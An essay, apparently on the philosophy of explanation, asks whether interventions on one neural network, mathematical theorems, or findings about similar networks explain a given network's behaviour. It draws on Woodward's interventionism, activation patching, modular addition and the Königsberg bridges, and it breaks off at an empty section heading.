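# Whether abstract structure or facts about similar systems can explain what a given system does

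## What it takes to explain one particular system

A scientific explanation answers a question about why something happened or why it is the way it is. Philosophers of science call the fact that needs explaining the *explanandum*, and whatever someone cites to explain it the *explanans*. If the explanandum is the smoke over a house, the explanans may be a fire in the kitchen. Most everyday explanations cite something about the system itself, usually a cause. Some explanations rest on mathematics instead. For example, the philosopher Marc Lange explains why nobody can divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children by citing the fact that 23 is not divisible by three. Others rest on similar systems, as when a vet explains one dog's limp by describing hip joints she has seen in other dogs of the breed.

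Philosophers disagree about whether mathematics or facts about other systems can explain what a given system does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, most of them assumed until fairly recently that every explanation conveys information about causes, and a number now reject that assumption. The disagreement matters in practice for research on artificial neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems. Researchers experiment on single networks, but they also prove theorems about whole classes of networks and apply conclusions about one network to another. It is not obvious that all of this work explains what the particular network someone is about to use does.

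### Explaining by what would have been different

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. David Hume tied causes to counterfactuals in 1748, writing that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* treats this as the first explicit definition of causation in terms of counterfactuals. Woodward and Hitchcock's *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* (2003) uses counterfactuals as the basis for an account of explanation, and the companion paper, Hitchcock and Woodward's *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (2003), illustrates the account with a plant.

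Suppose that the height of one particular plant follows the formula

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where Y is the height, X₁ the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertilizer, and U stands for unknown sources of error. The numbers a₁ and a₂ fix how much each unit of water or fertilizer adds. The explanandum is the height the plant reached. The explanans is the formula together with the amounts of water and fertilizer the plant received.

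Being able to calculate the plant's height from the formula is not enough to explain it. The rule that nobody who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant implies that a man who takes them will not. But the pills don't explain why he doesn't, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. The plant formula does better because it answers *what-if questions*, which ask how the explanandum would differ if something in the explanans were different. If the gardener had given the plant some extra water, ΔX₁, it would have grown taller by about a₁ΔX₁. The formula is not a law of nature and may be wrong about other plants, but Hitchcock and Woodward still count it as explanatory provided it is right about how this plant would respond to such changes.

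The changes they have in mind are *interventions*, which change one variable and affect the outcome, if at all, only through that variable. Giving a plant extra water from a can is an intervention on the amount of water, but spraying it with a high-pressure hose is not, because the jet itself may damage the plant and stunt its growth.

A claim about how tall this plant would have grown with more water is a *same-object counterfactual*, while a claim about how tall the neighbouring plant grew, or would grow, is an *other-object counterfactual*. A gardener can reasonably use the neighbour as evidence, but the claims are about different plants, so one can be true while the other is false, perhaps because the neighbour stands in better soil. Much of the philosophical disagreement is about how much this difference matters.

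### Networks, activations and patching

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. To run it, a computer turns the input into numbers and sends them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, combines them and passes on the results, called *activations*. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input. In a language model, the input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and the last layer produces a score for every token that could come next.

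During training, a program runs the network on many examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. No engineer writes the procedure that the network ends up following, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown, not built. Anyone who has the weights can trace every multiplication between input and output, but as the Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, such a trace doesn't answer people's questions about the model in a way they can understand.

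Interpretability research tries to supply those answers. Its mechanistic branch looks for the parts of a network, and the causal interactions among them, that produce a given behaviour. As Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, a task may have many possible solutions, so correct outputs don't show how the network produced them. Two pupils can both answer 56 to 7 × 8, one from memory and the other by adding eights. Researchers therefore intervene on the network's internals, and some state their conclusions in terms of *causal abstraction*, a formal relation in which a simple causal model and a network respond alike to matching interventions.

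The standard tool for such interventions is *activation patching*, which means replacing an internal value and watching the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a recipe for it. To find out how a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in".
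2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved one.
4. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary run.
5. Repeat for other activations, for instance layer by layer.

If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the overwritten activation carried information about the landmark. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan et al., 2026) presents a browser tool for running this procedure, made for people without a research background. In its example, a user drags the layer-20 activation at the word "Tower" from an Eiffel Tower prompt onto the Colosseum prompt, and the model then places the Colosseum in Paris. The other prompt determines what the experiment can detect. If the researcher instead patches from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro", she finds the part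 of the model that registers the language and learns little about landmarks.

Patching is an intervention in the same sense as adding the extra water. The researcher sets one activation directly and leaves the rest of the input and the weights unchanged, so any change in the output must come through that activation. The results show how this particular network would behave if that activation were different.

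It is also easy to read too much into patching results. Suppose that a component C gives the right result only when components A and B both carry the right information. If a researcher copies A's correct activation into a run on the wrong prompt, the answer stays wrong because B is still wrong. If she copies A's incorrect activation into a run on the right prompt, the answer becomes wrong. Someone who tried only the first experiment would conclude that A is irrelevant. Some networks also have backup components that take over when a main one fails. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and of corrupted input can change the conclusions researchers draw. A patching result also holds only for the kind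 of prompts used in the experiment.

### Three replies to one question

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero once it reaches a fixed number, the *modulus*. On a clock, for example, a three-hour meeting that begins at 10 ends at 1. With a modulus of 59, 40 + 30 gives 11, since 70 − 59 = 11. The task is simple enough to analyze exactly, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes it as a canonical problem for studying how networks learn.

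Suppose a laboratory has separately trained two networks, the target and the sibling, on this task from different random starting weights. Both get every sum right. Given 40 + 30, the target outputs 11, and three people each offer an explanation of why.

One person experimented on the target system. She saved an activation from an early layer during a run on 41 + 30 and pasted it into a run on 40 + 30, which changed the output from 11 to 12. Her answer, the patching reply, is that the output depends on that activation.

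Another reply, the arithmetic reply, uses the mathematics of the task. If the numbers from 0 to 58 are spaced equally around a circle, adding a number means moving that many places around it. Moving 70 places from 0 makes one full turn plus 11 places, ending at 11. Any device that adds correctly modulo 59 must therefore output 11 when the numbers sum to 70.

The last person has never looked inside the target network. He studied the sibling network and found that it represents each number as a point on a circle and adds the angles. His answer, the sibling reply, is that networks do modular addition this way.

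Only the patching reply is based on an experiment that changed the target. But a network that had memorised all 3,481 possible sums might respond to the same patch in the same way, so the experiment as described does not show what procedure the target follows.

The arithmetic reply omits the procedure, and it applies equally well to a pocket calculator programmed for the task. It shows why 11 is the correct answer, but to explain why the target produces 11, one has to add that the target answers correctly. The reply does support a what-if claim, that the correct sum would have been 10 with a modulus of 60. But changing the modulus changes the task, and the trained target, with its weights unchanged, would still produce 11.

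The sibling reply gives the fullest account of a procedure, but that procedure belongs to another network. Whether it carries over is partly a factual question, and the answer is disputed. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes in set-up lead networks to different algorithms for this task. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the supposedly different networks implement the same algorithm.

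The choice matters little for the target itself, because anyone who doubts it can run all 3,481 sums and check. Nobody can do that with a language model, which will receive prompts that no tester thought of, so anyone deciding whether to trust the model needs some reason to expect it to behave well on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two such reasons. One can trust a model because it has been right before, as one might trust an oracle, or because of what its internal workings show about how it reached the answer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research on the language model Llama-3.1-8B that gives an example of the second. A single circuit of 28 neurons in that model handles plain sums as well as questions such as which month comes six months after August. Knowing this would give a user some reason to expect the model to do well on additions of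 hours that she had never tried.

The three replies give very different support to such a decision. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines what a researcher can conclude from intervening on the activations of a chatbot that is supposed to refuse dangerous requests. If the intervention changes how often the model refuses, she may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that she has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round the refusals. So even the patching reply supports less trust than it seems to. A reply modelled on the arithmetic one would not help, because it assumes the reliability that the user is trying to establish. A developer who studied one version of a chatbot and released another would be relying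 on the sibling reply, which leaves it uncertain whether the two versions work alike.

### Where the views part

Philosophers have defended four relevant views. Hitchcock and Woodward hold that to explain an object is to show how that very object would differ under interventions, a view that favours the patching reply. Others also require an explanation to answer what-if questions, but allow the dependence to be mathematical as well as causal. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, includes Woodward's later work in this second group. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend explanations that show which details make no difference, and therefore why systems built differently behave alike. Pluralists accept more than one kind of explanation and hold that the right kind depends on the question.

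When the system is a neural network, these views differ on four questions. The first is whether the network has the structure that the explanation cites, since a network could give every correct sum without containing anything like a circle. The second is whether findings about a similar network explain the target network or only provide evidence about it. The third is whether a theorem that holds for every network of some class explains the behaviour of any one member. The fourth is what kind of thing the system is. Buijsman argues that a machine-learning system is an abstract mathematical object, whereas Erasmus and colleagues, whom he quotes, describe the operations of each layer as causal processes.

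## The view that only dependence within the object explains

Hitchcock and Woodward would have good reason to accept the patching reply, because it describes how the target network itself responds to a change. Their reasons come from a general account of what a causal explanation contains and what makes one explanation deeper than another.

In that account every explanation has the same form:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ

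Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)

therefore Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The capital letters stand for variables, which are properties of the object that can take different values. The top line gives the actual values of the explanatory variables. The middle line is a generalization that relates those variables to Y, and the bottom line gives the value of Y to be explained.

Take the plant again, with invented numbers. Each litre of water adds 2 centimetres and each gram of fertilizer adds half a centimetre. The plant received 10 litres and 20 grams, and the unknown sources of error happened to cancel out. Its height in centimetres is then

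Y = 2 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 30

This calculation explains the height only if it meets two conditions. The amounts must be at least approximately those the plant received. The formula must also keep holding under some *testing interventions*, which are interventions that would change Y if the formula is right. Giving the plant 12 litres is one, because the formula then gives 34 centimetres instead of 30. The formula passes this test if the plant would in fact have grown to about 34. Taking away a litre of water and adding 4 grams of fertilizer would not test the formula, because it gives 30 either way.

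A generalization that holds under such interventions is *invariant*, and its *range of invariance* is the set of changes to the object under which it holds. An invariant generalization need not be a law or hold for other plants.

Many true generalizations fail the test. Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) gives the example "All the coins in my pocket are dimes". This stays true when the weather changes, but so does almost any accidental truth. The relevant change is putting a different kind of coin into the pocket. A penny put there doesn't turn into a dime, so being in the pocket doesn't explain why any of the coins is a dime.

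The definition of an intervention refers to the object itself. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward 2000) first requires that an intervention change a property of one individual, and that the same individual then have the new value. Woodward doubts that anyone has a coherent idea of changing a raven into a kitten. If nobody does, nothing counts as an intervention on what kind of animal a raven is, and comparing ravens with kittens doesn't change that.

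A doctor can't both give a drug to a patient and withhold it from her, so medical researchers, Woodward says, use an indirect method. They divide patients into two groups, treat one, and compare how many recover in each. The data come from many people, but the researchers want to know whether a patient who went without the drug would have recovered with it. The other patients serve only as evidence about her, as the neighbouring plant did for the gardener.

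The indirect method is often unnecessary with a neural network, because a researcher can run the same network on the same prompt with and without a patch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such experiments are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene at any point in the network as precisely as they like. The same-object requirement is therefore easier to meet here than almost anywhere else in science.

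### Range of invariance against scope

Any explanation needs some generality, since a bare record of the water, the fertilizer and the height could not be used to answer what-if questions. The dispute is over which kind of generality makes an explanation better. One candidate is *scope*, the number of systems to which a generalization applies. Hitchcock and Woodward reject it in favour of "generality with respect to other possible properties of the very object or system" being explained. A generalization with wide scope supports many other-object counterfactuals, but they prefer one with a wide range of invariance, which supports many *intervention counterfactuals* about how this object would behave if an intervention changed it.

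Galileo's law of free fall illustrates what they mean by depth. The law is h = 4.9t², where h is the height in metres from which something falls and t is the time in seconds the fall takes. A stone that falls for three seconds therefore fell 44.1 metres. The law can also be used to answer a what-if question about the stone, because it implies that a fall from 19.6 metres would have taken two seconds. But the law fails if the stone starts from a height large compared with the earth's radius, or if it falls on Mars.

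Newton's laws cover those cases because they include the planet's mass and radius as variables. They imply that the same drop on Mars would take almost five seconds, ignoring air resistance. Hitchcock and Woodward consider Newton's explanation of the stone's fall deeper because it shows more of what the falling time depends on. Similarly, a theory of how plants grow would explain our plant's height more deeply than the formula does, even if it predicted the height less accurately.

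The width of a generalization's range of invariance depends on which changes it holds under, not only on how many. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a contorted version of Galileo's law that gives the right falling time for a few selected heights and the wrong time for every height in between. They compare it to a stopped watch, which is right twice a day. To rule out such formulas, they suggest that a generalization should hold for all values close to the actual ones. How a variable changes can also matter. Pouring a summer's worth of water on the plant on the last day of the season will not make it much taller, so a formula that uses only the total amount has a narrower range than one that uses the amount given each week. Both points apply to patching. For example, an account of a network that fits three chosen patches but fails for slightly different ones has the same fault as the contorted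 law.

Scope, by contrast, can grow without adding depth. Suppose someone joins Galileo's law to the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and calls the result a single law. This law applies to both falling bodies and gases, so it has wider scope than either half. Yet it explains the stone's three-second fall no better than Galileo's law does alone, because the extra counterfactuals it supports are all about gases.

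The same example helps with an old problem for Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's view that explaining something means deriving it from laws. One can derive Galileo's law approximately from Newton's laws, and one can also derive it from the combined law, which contains it. Both derivations are valid, but only the one from Newton's laws explains anything. On Hitchcock and Woodward's account, this is because Newton's laws show which law would replace Galileo's near the earth's surface if the earth had a different mass or radius. Changing the variables in the combined law never makes Galileo's law false, so the combined law doesn't show what Galileo's law depends on.

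A defender of scope could reply that nobody would take such a patchwork for a real law, and that scope matters only when a generalization covers things of the same kind. Hitchcock and Woodward have a second example that this reply doesn't answer. They imagine two neural circuits. Many kinds of animal, from snails to humans, have the circuit N1, and the same generalizations describe it in all of them. Only one species of snail has N2. Suppose the generalizations about N1 and N2 hold under exactly the same interventions. Then a biologist can explain what N2 does in her snail just as deeply as a colleague can explain what N1 does in his. The colleague's generalizations apply to far more animals, but he learns nothing more from that about what the activity in his own snail depends on.

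I find the two-circuits case hard to resist when the question is about one snail.

If zoologists discovered that mice also have N2, the biologist would learn something about mice, but her explanation of the snail would be no better or worse than before.

A generalization can also have wide scope and no explanatory power. The radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe, and hardly any generalization has wider scope than that. But Hitchcock and Woodward doubt that there is any well-defined testing intervention for this generalization, so they don't count it as explanatory.

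### Why wider application can look like depth

Many philosophers have had the opposite intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jerry Fodor, who in 1981 defended everyday explanations in terms of beliefs and desires partly because they would also apply to Martians or suitable AI systems, if they existed. Brad Weslake argued in 2010 that an explanation can be deeper because it applies to systems that are physically impossible but conceivable. For instance, the laws of thermodynamics could hold both for a gas of Newtonian particles and for a gas made of something quite different. A theory of Newtonian particles covers only the first, so Weslake considers the thermodynamic explanation deeper.

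Interventionists hold that facts about similar systems don't explain what a given system does, because they don't show what its behavior depends on. If Anna took an umbrella because she believed it would rain, discovering Martians who also carry umbrellas would show nothing new about what her action depended on. Likewise, comparing a gas in a laboratory with an impossible gas that obeys the same laws would show nothing new about what the real gas's behavior depends on.

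This answer works if we want to explain what one object did. It is less convincing if we want to explain why many objects behave alike, and some of the appeal of scope probably comes from confusing the two questions. In the encyclopedia's discussion of lung cancer, any single carcinogen in tobacco smoke makes a difference to only some cases of the disease, whereas smoking makes a difference to most of them. Smoking is therefore the better answer for a health ministry that wants to explain how common the disease is. But the number of other smokers who fell ill doesn't deepen the explanation of one patient's tumour, though it may give her doctor more evidence that smoking caused it.

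Weslake and Laura Franklin-Hall have also raised an objection that seems to me more serious for neural networks.

One objection to judging an explanation's depth by how many what-if questions it answers is that the most detailed explanation would always be the deepest. For a network, that would be the complete list of its weights and operations. Anyone with the list can work out what the network would do after any change to any activation, but few people would say that these billions of numbers explain why a chatbot refused a request.

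Woodward's later work suggests a solution. Details can matter in general but make no further difference once the values of some coarser variables are known. Given the temperature and volume of a gas, for example, the exact paths of its molecules make almost no difference to its pressure. If a network has such coarse variables, such as one that records which city a landmark is in, an explanation can use them and leave out the individual numbers. Researchers must find out by experiment whether a given network has them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Someone who must guarantee that a safety-critical system works needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour.

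Hitchcock and Woodward's account covers causal explanation, but they allow that there may also be non-causal explanations, for instance of why the stability of planetary orbits depends on the number of dimensions of space. Such an explanation would still have to answer what-if questions.

### Explaining one network

On this view, explaining an AI system's decision takes more than a single counterfactual. Suppose a bank's algorithm refuses a loan, and the bank tells the applicant that she would have got it with an income of 900 a week instead of 800. That answers one what-if question, but not what would have happened at 850, or whether a smaller loan would have made up for the lower income. A rule that correctly relates income and loan size to the algorithm's decisions would answer all three. Hitchcock and Woodward make a similar complaint about David Lewis's early theory of causal explanation.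 They object that learning only that one event caused another tells us what would have happened without the cause, but not how the effect would have varied with it.

Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "tench", the name of a fish, because it detects human fingers. In nearly all its training photographs of tench, an angler was holding the fish. One possible explanation is that networks tend to pick up on any feature that regularly accompanies the right answer in their training data. On the interventionist view, this generalization helps to explain the mistake because it implies that the classifier would have behaved differently after training on pictures of tench in water. The generalization would also cover a hiring program that rejects women because most of the engineers in its data were men. That breadth makes the explanation sound deep, but on this view it does not help to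 explain the classifier. It is debatable whether a classifier trained on different pictures would still be the same classifier, since its weights would be different.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability has a similar focus on the individual network. They define it as the study of model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations of neural networks.

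A *model-level* explanation concerns the network alone. The product people use also contains software that picks a token from the model's scores, and it may contain search tools or several models working together. A system-level explanation would cover how all these parts interact.

An *ontic* explanation cites things that really exist in the network, not idealizations that merely help people predict what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that an account by Varma and colleagues (2023) may not be ontic, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of how efficient a circuit is.

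A *causal-mechanistic* explanation traces every step of the process from input to output. This rules out explanations based only on a correlation, a purpose or a general law. For example, a linguist who explains the structure of a language by citing laws of universal grammar has not described a chain of causes. Finally, an explanation is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

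By this definition, the arithmetic reply is not a mechanistic explanation of why the target network output 11, because it describes no steps inside the network. The sibling reply does describe steps, but the target may not take the same ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define *explanatory faithfulness* as the extent to which the intermediate values an explanation gives for each layer match the model's own activations over some range of inputs. Matching the model's outputs is not enough. The person who studied the sibling may therefore have described the target correctly, but he can't know that until somebody looks inside the target.

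The definition is stricter than Hitchcock and Woodward's account in one respect. Hitchcock and Woodward count the plant formula as a shallow explanation, although it leaves out what happens between watering the plant and measuring it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would require the steps in between. Similarly, the patching reply identifies an activation on which the output depends, which is enough for a minimal explanation in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, but it leaves out most of the path from input to output.

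Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim less in another respect, because they are defining the scope of a research field and say that other kinds of interpretability can be useful. Someone could accept their definition and still believe that a theorem explains a network's behaviour, as long as she didn't call the explanation mechanistic.

### When two causes are each enough

Interventions can mislead when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, a situation philosophers call *overdetermination*. In the textbook example, two marksmen shoot a prisoner at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, so he would have died even if one marksman had held his fire. Judged by that counterfactual alone, neither shot made a difference.

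Woodward set such cases aside in his papers of 1997 and 2000. Both papers deal with explaining general or repeatable phenomena, such as the strength of the electric field around a charged wire, and such cases cause trouble mainly when the thing to be explained is a particular event. Interpretability researchers often can't set them aside, because they want to know why a model gave one particular answer, and networks often contain components that can stand in for each other. Aaron Mueller objected in 2024 that interventions on neural networks miss overdetermined causes.

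Suppose components A and B of a language model each pass on the information that the Colosseum is in Rome, and either is enough to produce the answer "Rome". A researcher overwrites A with an activation from a prompt that mentions no landmark. The answer is still "Rome", because B is intact. She restores A, overwrites B, and gets "Rome" again. If she only overwrites one component at a time, she will conclude that neither matters.

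The mistake is to change only one component at a time. Hitchcock and Woodward's account allows an explanation to include any number of variables, and an intervention that tests it may change several of them together. Here the correct generalization is that the model answers "Rome" if A or B carries the information. Overwriting either component alone would not change the answer, but overwriting both would, so the generalization passes the test.

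The researcher can also patch in the other direction. Copying the activation of either A or B alone from the Colosseum run into the run without a landmark makes the model output "Rome". Either component is enough here, whereas the model in Heimersheim and Nanda's case needs both. Patching in both directions detects both of these simple arrangements, though real networks may combine them in more complicated ways. Testing components jointly is thorough, but the number of tests grows quickly. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three.

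Joint tests can also make a backup component look like a cause of the original answer. If B becomes active only when A fails, disabling A will make B look important, even though B contributed nothing to that answer. B is then like the birth control pills taken by the man in the earlier example, which would have prevented pregnancy if he had been able to become pregnant, but in fact do nothing. To tell a backup from a second working cause, the researcher has to check what B was doing in the ordinary run. She can do that by inspecting the same network, so overdetermination is a reason to experiment on that network more carefully, but it doesn't show that arithmetic or a sibling network could explain the answer instead.

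## The view that mathematical dependence explains too

Hitchcock and Woodward allowed for non-causal explanations but did not develop the idea, and other philosophers have since tried to work out what such explanations look like. Saatsi and Pexton made an early attempt in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation* (2013), using Kleiber's law, the regularity that an animal's metabolic rate is roughly proportional to the three-quarter power of its mass. They argued that Woodward's account has a counterfactual part and a causal part, and that we can explain regularities like this one without the causal part.

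Most of the later discussion has been about a walk through an eighteenth-century city.

### The seven bridges of Königsberg

A river divided Königsberg into four land masses, connected by seven bridges. Five of the bridges touched the central island, and three touched each of the other land masses. Nobody ever managed to walk through the city crossing every bridge exactly once, and the mathematician Leonhard Euler showed why.

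Whenever a walker passes through a land mass, she uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. If an odd number of bridges touch it, one is left over, so her walk has to begin or end there. A walk has only one beginning and one end, so she can cross every bridge exactly once only if at most two land masses have an odd number of bridges, and Königsberg had four.

Euler's general condition is that a connected system of bridges allows such a walk if and only if zero or two land masses have an odd number of bridges. Exactly one is impossible, because adding up the bridges at every land mass counts each bridge twice, once at each end, so the total is even. In Königsberg the total is 5 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 14, twice the number of bridges. If two land masses have an odd number, the walker starts at one of them and finishes at the other. If none do, she finishes where she started.

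If the city had built an eighth bridge between the two banks, each bank would have had four bridges, and only the island and the eastern land would have had an odd number. A walker could then have crossed all eight bridges once each by going from the island to the north bank, back to the island, to the south bank, back to the island, to the east, to the north bank, over the new bridge to the south bank, and finally to the east.

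| Change to the city | Island | North | South | East | Odd counts | Walk over every bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Impossible |
| Add a north–south bridge | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Possible between the island and the east |
| Remove the island–east bridge | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Possible between the two banks |
| Add a north–south and an island–east bridge | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Possible, ending at the start |

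Any other single new bridge between two land masses would also have worked, because it would have made two of the four odd counts even. Demolishing any one of the old bridges has the same effect, and in this city it never cuts off a land mass. A round tour requires at least two changes.

Every row of the table is about Königsberg, with changes to the city but not to the theorem. The claim about the eighth bridge is therefore a same-object counterfactual, like the claim about the plant with more water.

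Water makes a plant grow through a process that takes weeks and could go wrong, whereas no process leads from the eighth bridge to the possibility of the walk, because building the bridge already makes the walk possible. Jansson and Saatsi (2016), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, do not think this rules out explanation. On their account, an explanation relates variables, which are different aspects of a system, and two variables can change in a single event.

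It matters that the system is the city and not the *graph* that represents it, a diagram with a point for each land mass and a line for each bridge. A city can gain a bridge and remain the same city, but adding a line to a graph makes it a different graph. Someone trying to explain the graph itself therefore couldn't say what would be true of that same graph if it had been different.

Christopher Pincock objected in 2015 that some very abstract explanations are not about any particular object, so the idea of changing "the same object" doesn't apply to them. Jansson and Saatsi reply that most causal explanations aren't about a particular object either. A physicist usually explains the period of simple pendulums in general, not of the one on her desk, and she needs to know how that period varies with length. This reply loosens Hitchcock and Woodward's requirement from "same object" to "same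 kind of system", though the Königsberg explanation doesn't need the looser version.

### Reutlinger's general theory

Alexander Reutlinger turned the idea into a theory of all explanations, causal or not, in *Is There A Monist Theory of Causal and Noncausal Explanations?* (2016). On this theory an explanation consists of generalizations together with auxiliary statements about the case. Emmerson (2021), in *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation*, lists its three conditions:

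- The generalizations, the auxiliary statements and the statement of the explanandum are all true, at least approximately.
- The generalizations and auxiliary statements logically entail the explanandum, or they give it some probability, which need not be high.
- The generalizations support at least one counterfactual of this form: if the auxiliary statements had been different in some way that the generalizations allow, the explanandum or its probability would have been different too.

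For Königsberg, the generalization is Euler's theorem, and the auxiliary statements say that the layout is connected and how many bridges meet each of the four land areas. Together they entail that the walk is impossible, and the theorem implies that an eighth bridge would have made it possible. The plant formula also meets the theory's conditions, while citing a man's birth control pills to explain why he isn't pregnant still does not. Reutlinger also applies the theory to universality in physics, where systems with different small-scale make-up can behave alike on a large scale.

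The theory also counts the arithmetic reply from the modular-addition example as an explanation. The generalization is the arithmetic of remainders, and the auxiliary statements are that the inputs were 40 and 30 and that the target network adds correctly. Together these entail the output 11. If somebody had entered 41 instead of 40, the target would have output 12, which is a claim about this particular network. So an answer that Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not call mechanistic meets all of Reutlinger's conditions.

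The explanation meets Reutlinger's conditions, but its statement that the target adds correctly already assumes most of what needed explaining. The conditions allow this because they don't require the auxiliary statements to be informative. In the Königsberg case, by contrast, anyone can count the bridges without trying the walk.

### Does the mathematics explain by showing dependence?

Pincock and Lange agree that Euler explained why the walk fails, but they would deny that he did it by showing what the walk depends on. Pincock thinks the explanation is good because it abstracts from the physical details, so it would still apply if the bridges turned to gold. Lange thinks it shows that the walk had to fail, with a stronger necessity than any law of nature provides.

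Jansson and Saatsi answer by distinguishing three ways an explanation can be abstract. It may hold whatever the system is made of, under different laws of nature, or for a wide range of values of the variables it cites, which is close to Hitchcock and Woodward's range of invariance. The best-known mathematical explanations are highly abstract in all three ways, so it is easy to mistake which one matters to the explanation. Jansson and Saatsi think that only holding for a wider range of values adds explanatory power.

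Jansson and Saatsi's first test uses the strawberries. Suppose you know that dividing 23 strawberries evenly among three children is mathematically impossible, but you don't know which other numbers would fail. They doubt that you have an explanation at all. If you then learn that 24 strawberries would have worked, you have a very thin one. If you learn that exactly the multiples of three work, you have a good one. At each stage, what you know is equally independent of the physics of strawberries, but you have more information about how the outcome depends on their number.

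The other test is set in Königsberg, where a king wants a round tour of the city but has no mathematicians and can't afford more than two bridges between any two land masses. His servants draw every layout within the budget, a few hundred in all, and find that a round tour is possible exactly when every land mass has an even number of bridges. They can now tell him why his city has no tour and what to build. Euler's theorem also covers layouts the servants didn't draw, such as one with three bridges between the same two land masses or one with a fifth land mass. But the servants' rule, just like the theorem, holds whether the bridges are stone or gold and whatever the laws of physics are. Jansson and Saatsi conclude that the theorem explains more deeply only because it applies to more changes.

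This comparison is less clear-cut than they suggest, because Euler's argument about arriving and leaving also shows why an odd count is an obstacle, while a list of layouts doesn't. If the servants had the full theorem without the proof, they could answer every what-if question about bridges, but they might still reasonably ask why the rule holds. Lange could say that the proof supplies the missing part by showing that the tour had to fail. The strawberry test is better, but it shows only that an explanation of this kind needs information about dependence, not that such information is enough.

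Jansson and Saatsi have another argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about depth. Ordinary causal explanations are also abstract in all three ways. The formula for a pendulum's period holds regardless of what keeps the cord from stretching and whether gravity is a force or a curvature of space and time. Yet nobody concludes that the formula explains by showing what doesn't matter. Lange and Pincock would have to say how abstract an explanation must be before it works in a different way, and Jansson and Saatsi find no satisfactory answer in the work of either.

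### Changes that nobody can make

Woodward's later position is more permissive than his early one. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (2018), he considers several ways of weakening the criteria for causal explanation that he set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). One is to allow the generalization that connects explanans and explanandum to hold for mathematical or conceptual reasons. This would admit the Königsberg case, where people can change the bridges but the link between their layout and whether the walk is possible is mathematical. Another is to still require that an explanation answer what-if questions, but not that the answers describe interventions. The most radical is to drop the what-if requirement, so that information about what is irrelevant could count as explanatory by itself. Jansson and Saatsi would resist that change.

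An explanation of why planets have stable orbits illustrates how something could be explained without interventions. Gravity spreads out from the sun as if over the surface of a growing sphere. In three-dimensional space, that surface grows with the square of the distance r, so the pull weakens as 1/r². It would weaken as 1/r³ in four dimensions and as 1/r⁴ in five. A planet stays in a circular orbit because the pull balances its tendency to fly outwards, which varies as 1/r³ if its angular momentum is constant.

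If something pushes the planet to half its distance from the sun, its outward tendency becomes eight times as strong. In three dimensions the sun's pull becomes only four times as strong, so the planet moves out again. In four dimensions the pull also becomes eight times as strong, so the two still balance. Nothing brings the planet back, and any inward speed it has picked up carries it towards the sun. In five dimensions the pull becomes sixteen times as strong and draws the planet in.

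So we can say what would have happened to the orbits if space had had another dimension. But Woodward wrote in 2003 that it seems implausible to read this answer as a claim about interventions on the number of dimensions. He gave no reason, and Emmerson suggests that the laws of nature rule out such an intervention.

The answer is also less secure than the one about the eighth bridge, because it assumes that gravity weakens with distance in the way just described and that the rest of Newton's physics stays the same. If gravity in four dimensions still weakened as 1/r², the orbits would be stable. Anyone who uses the orbit case to show that explanations can do without interventions has to say why gravity should be assumed to weaken in the way described rather than as 1/r². Nobody has to make such a choice in the bridge case, because workmen could build an eighth bridge.

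### Interventions without causes

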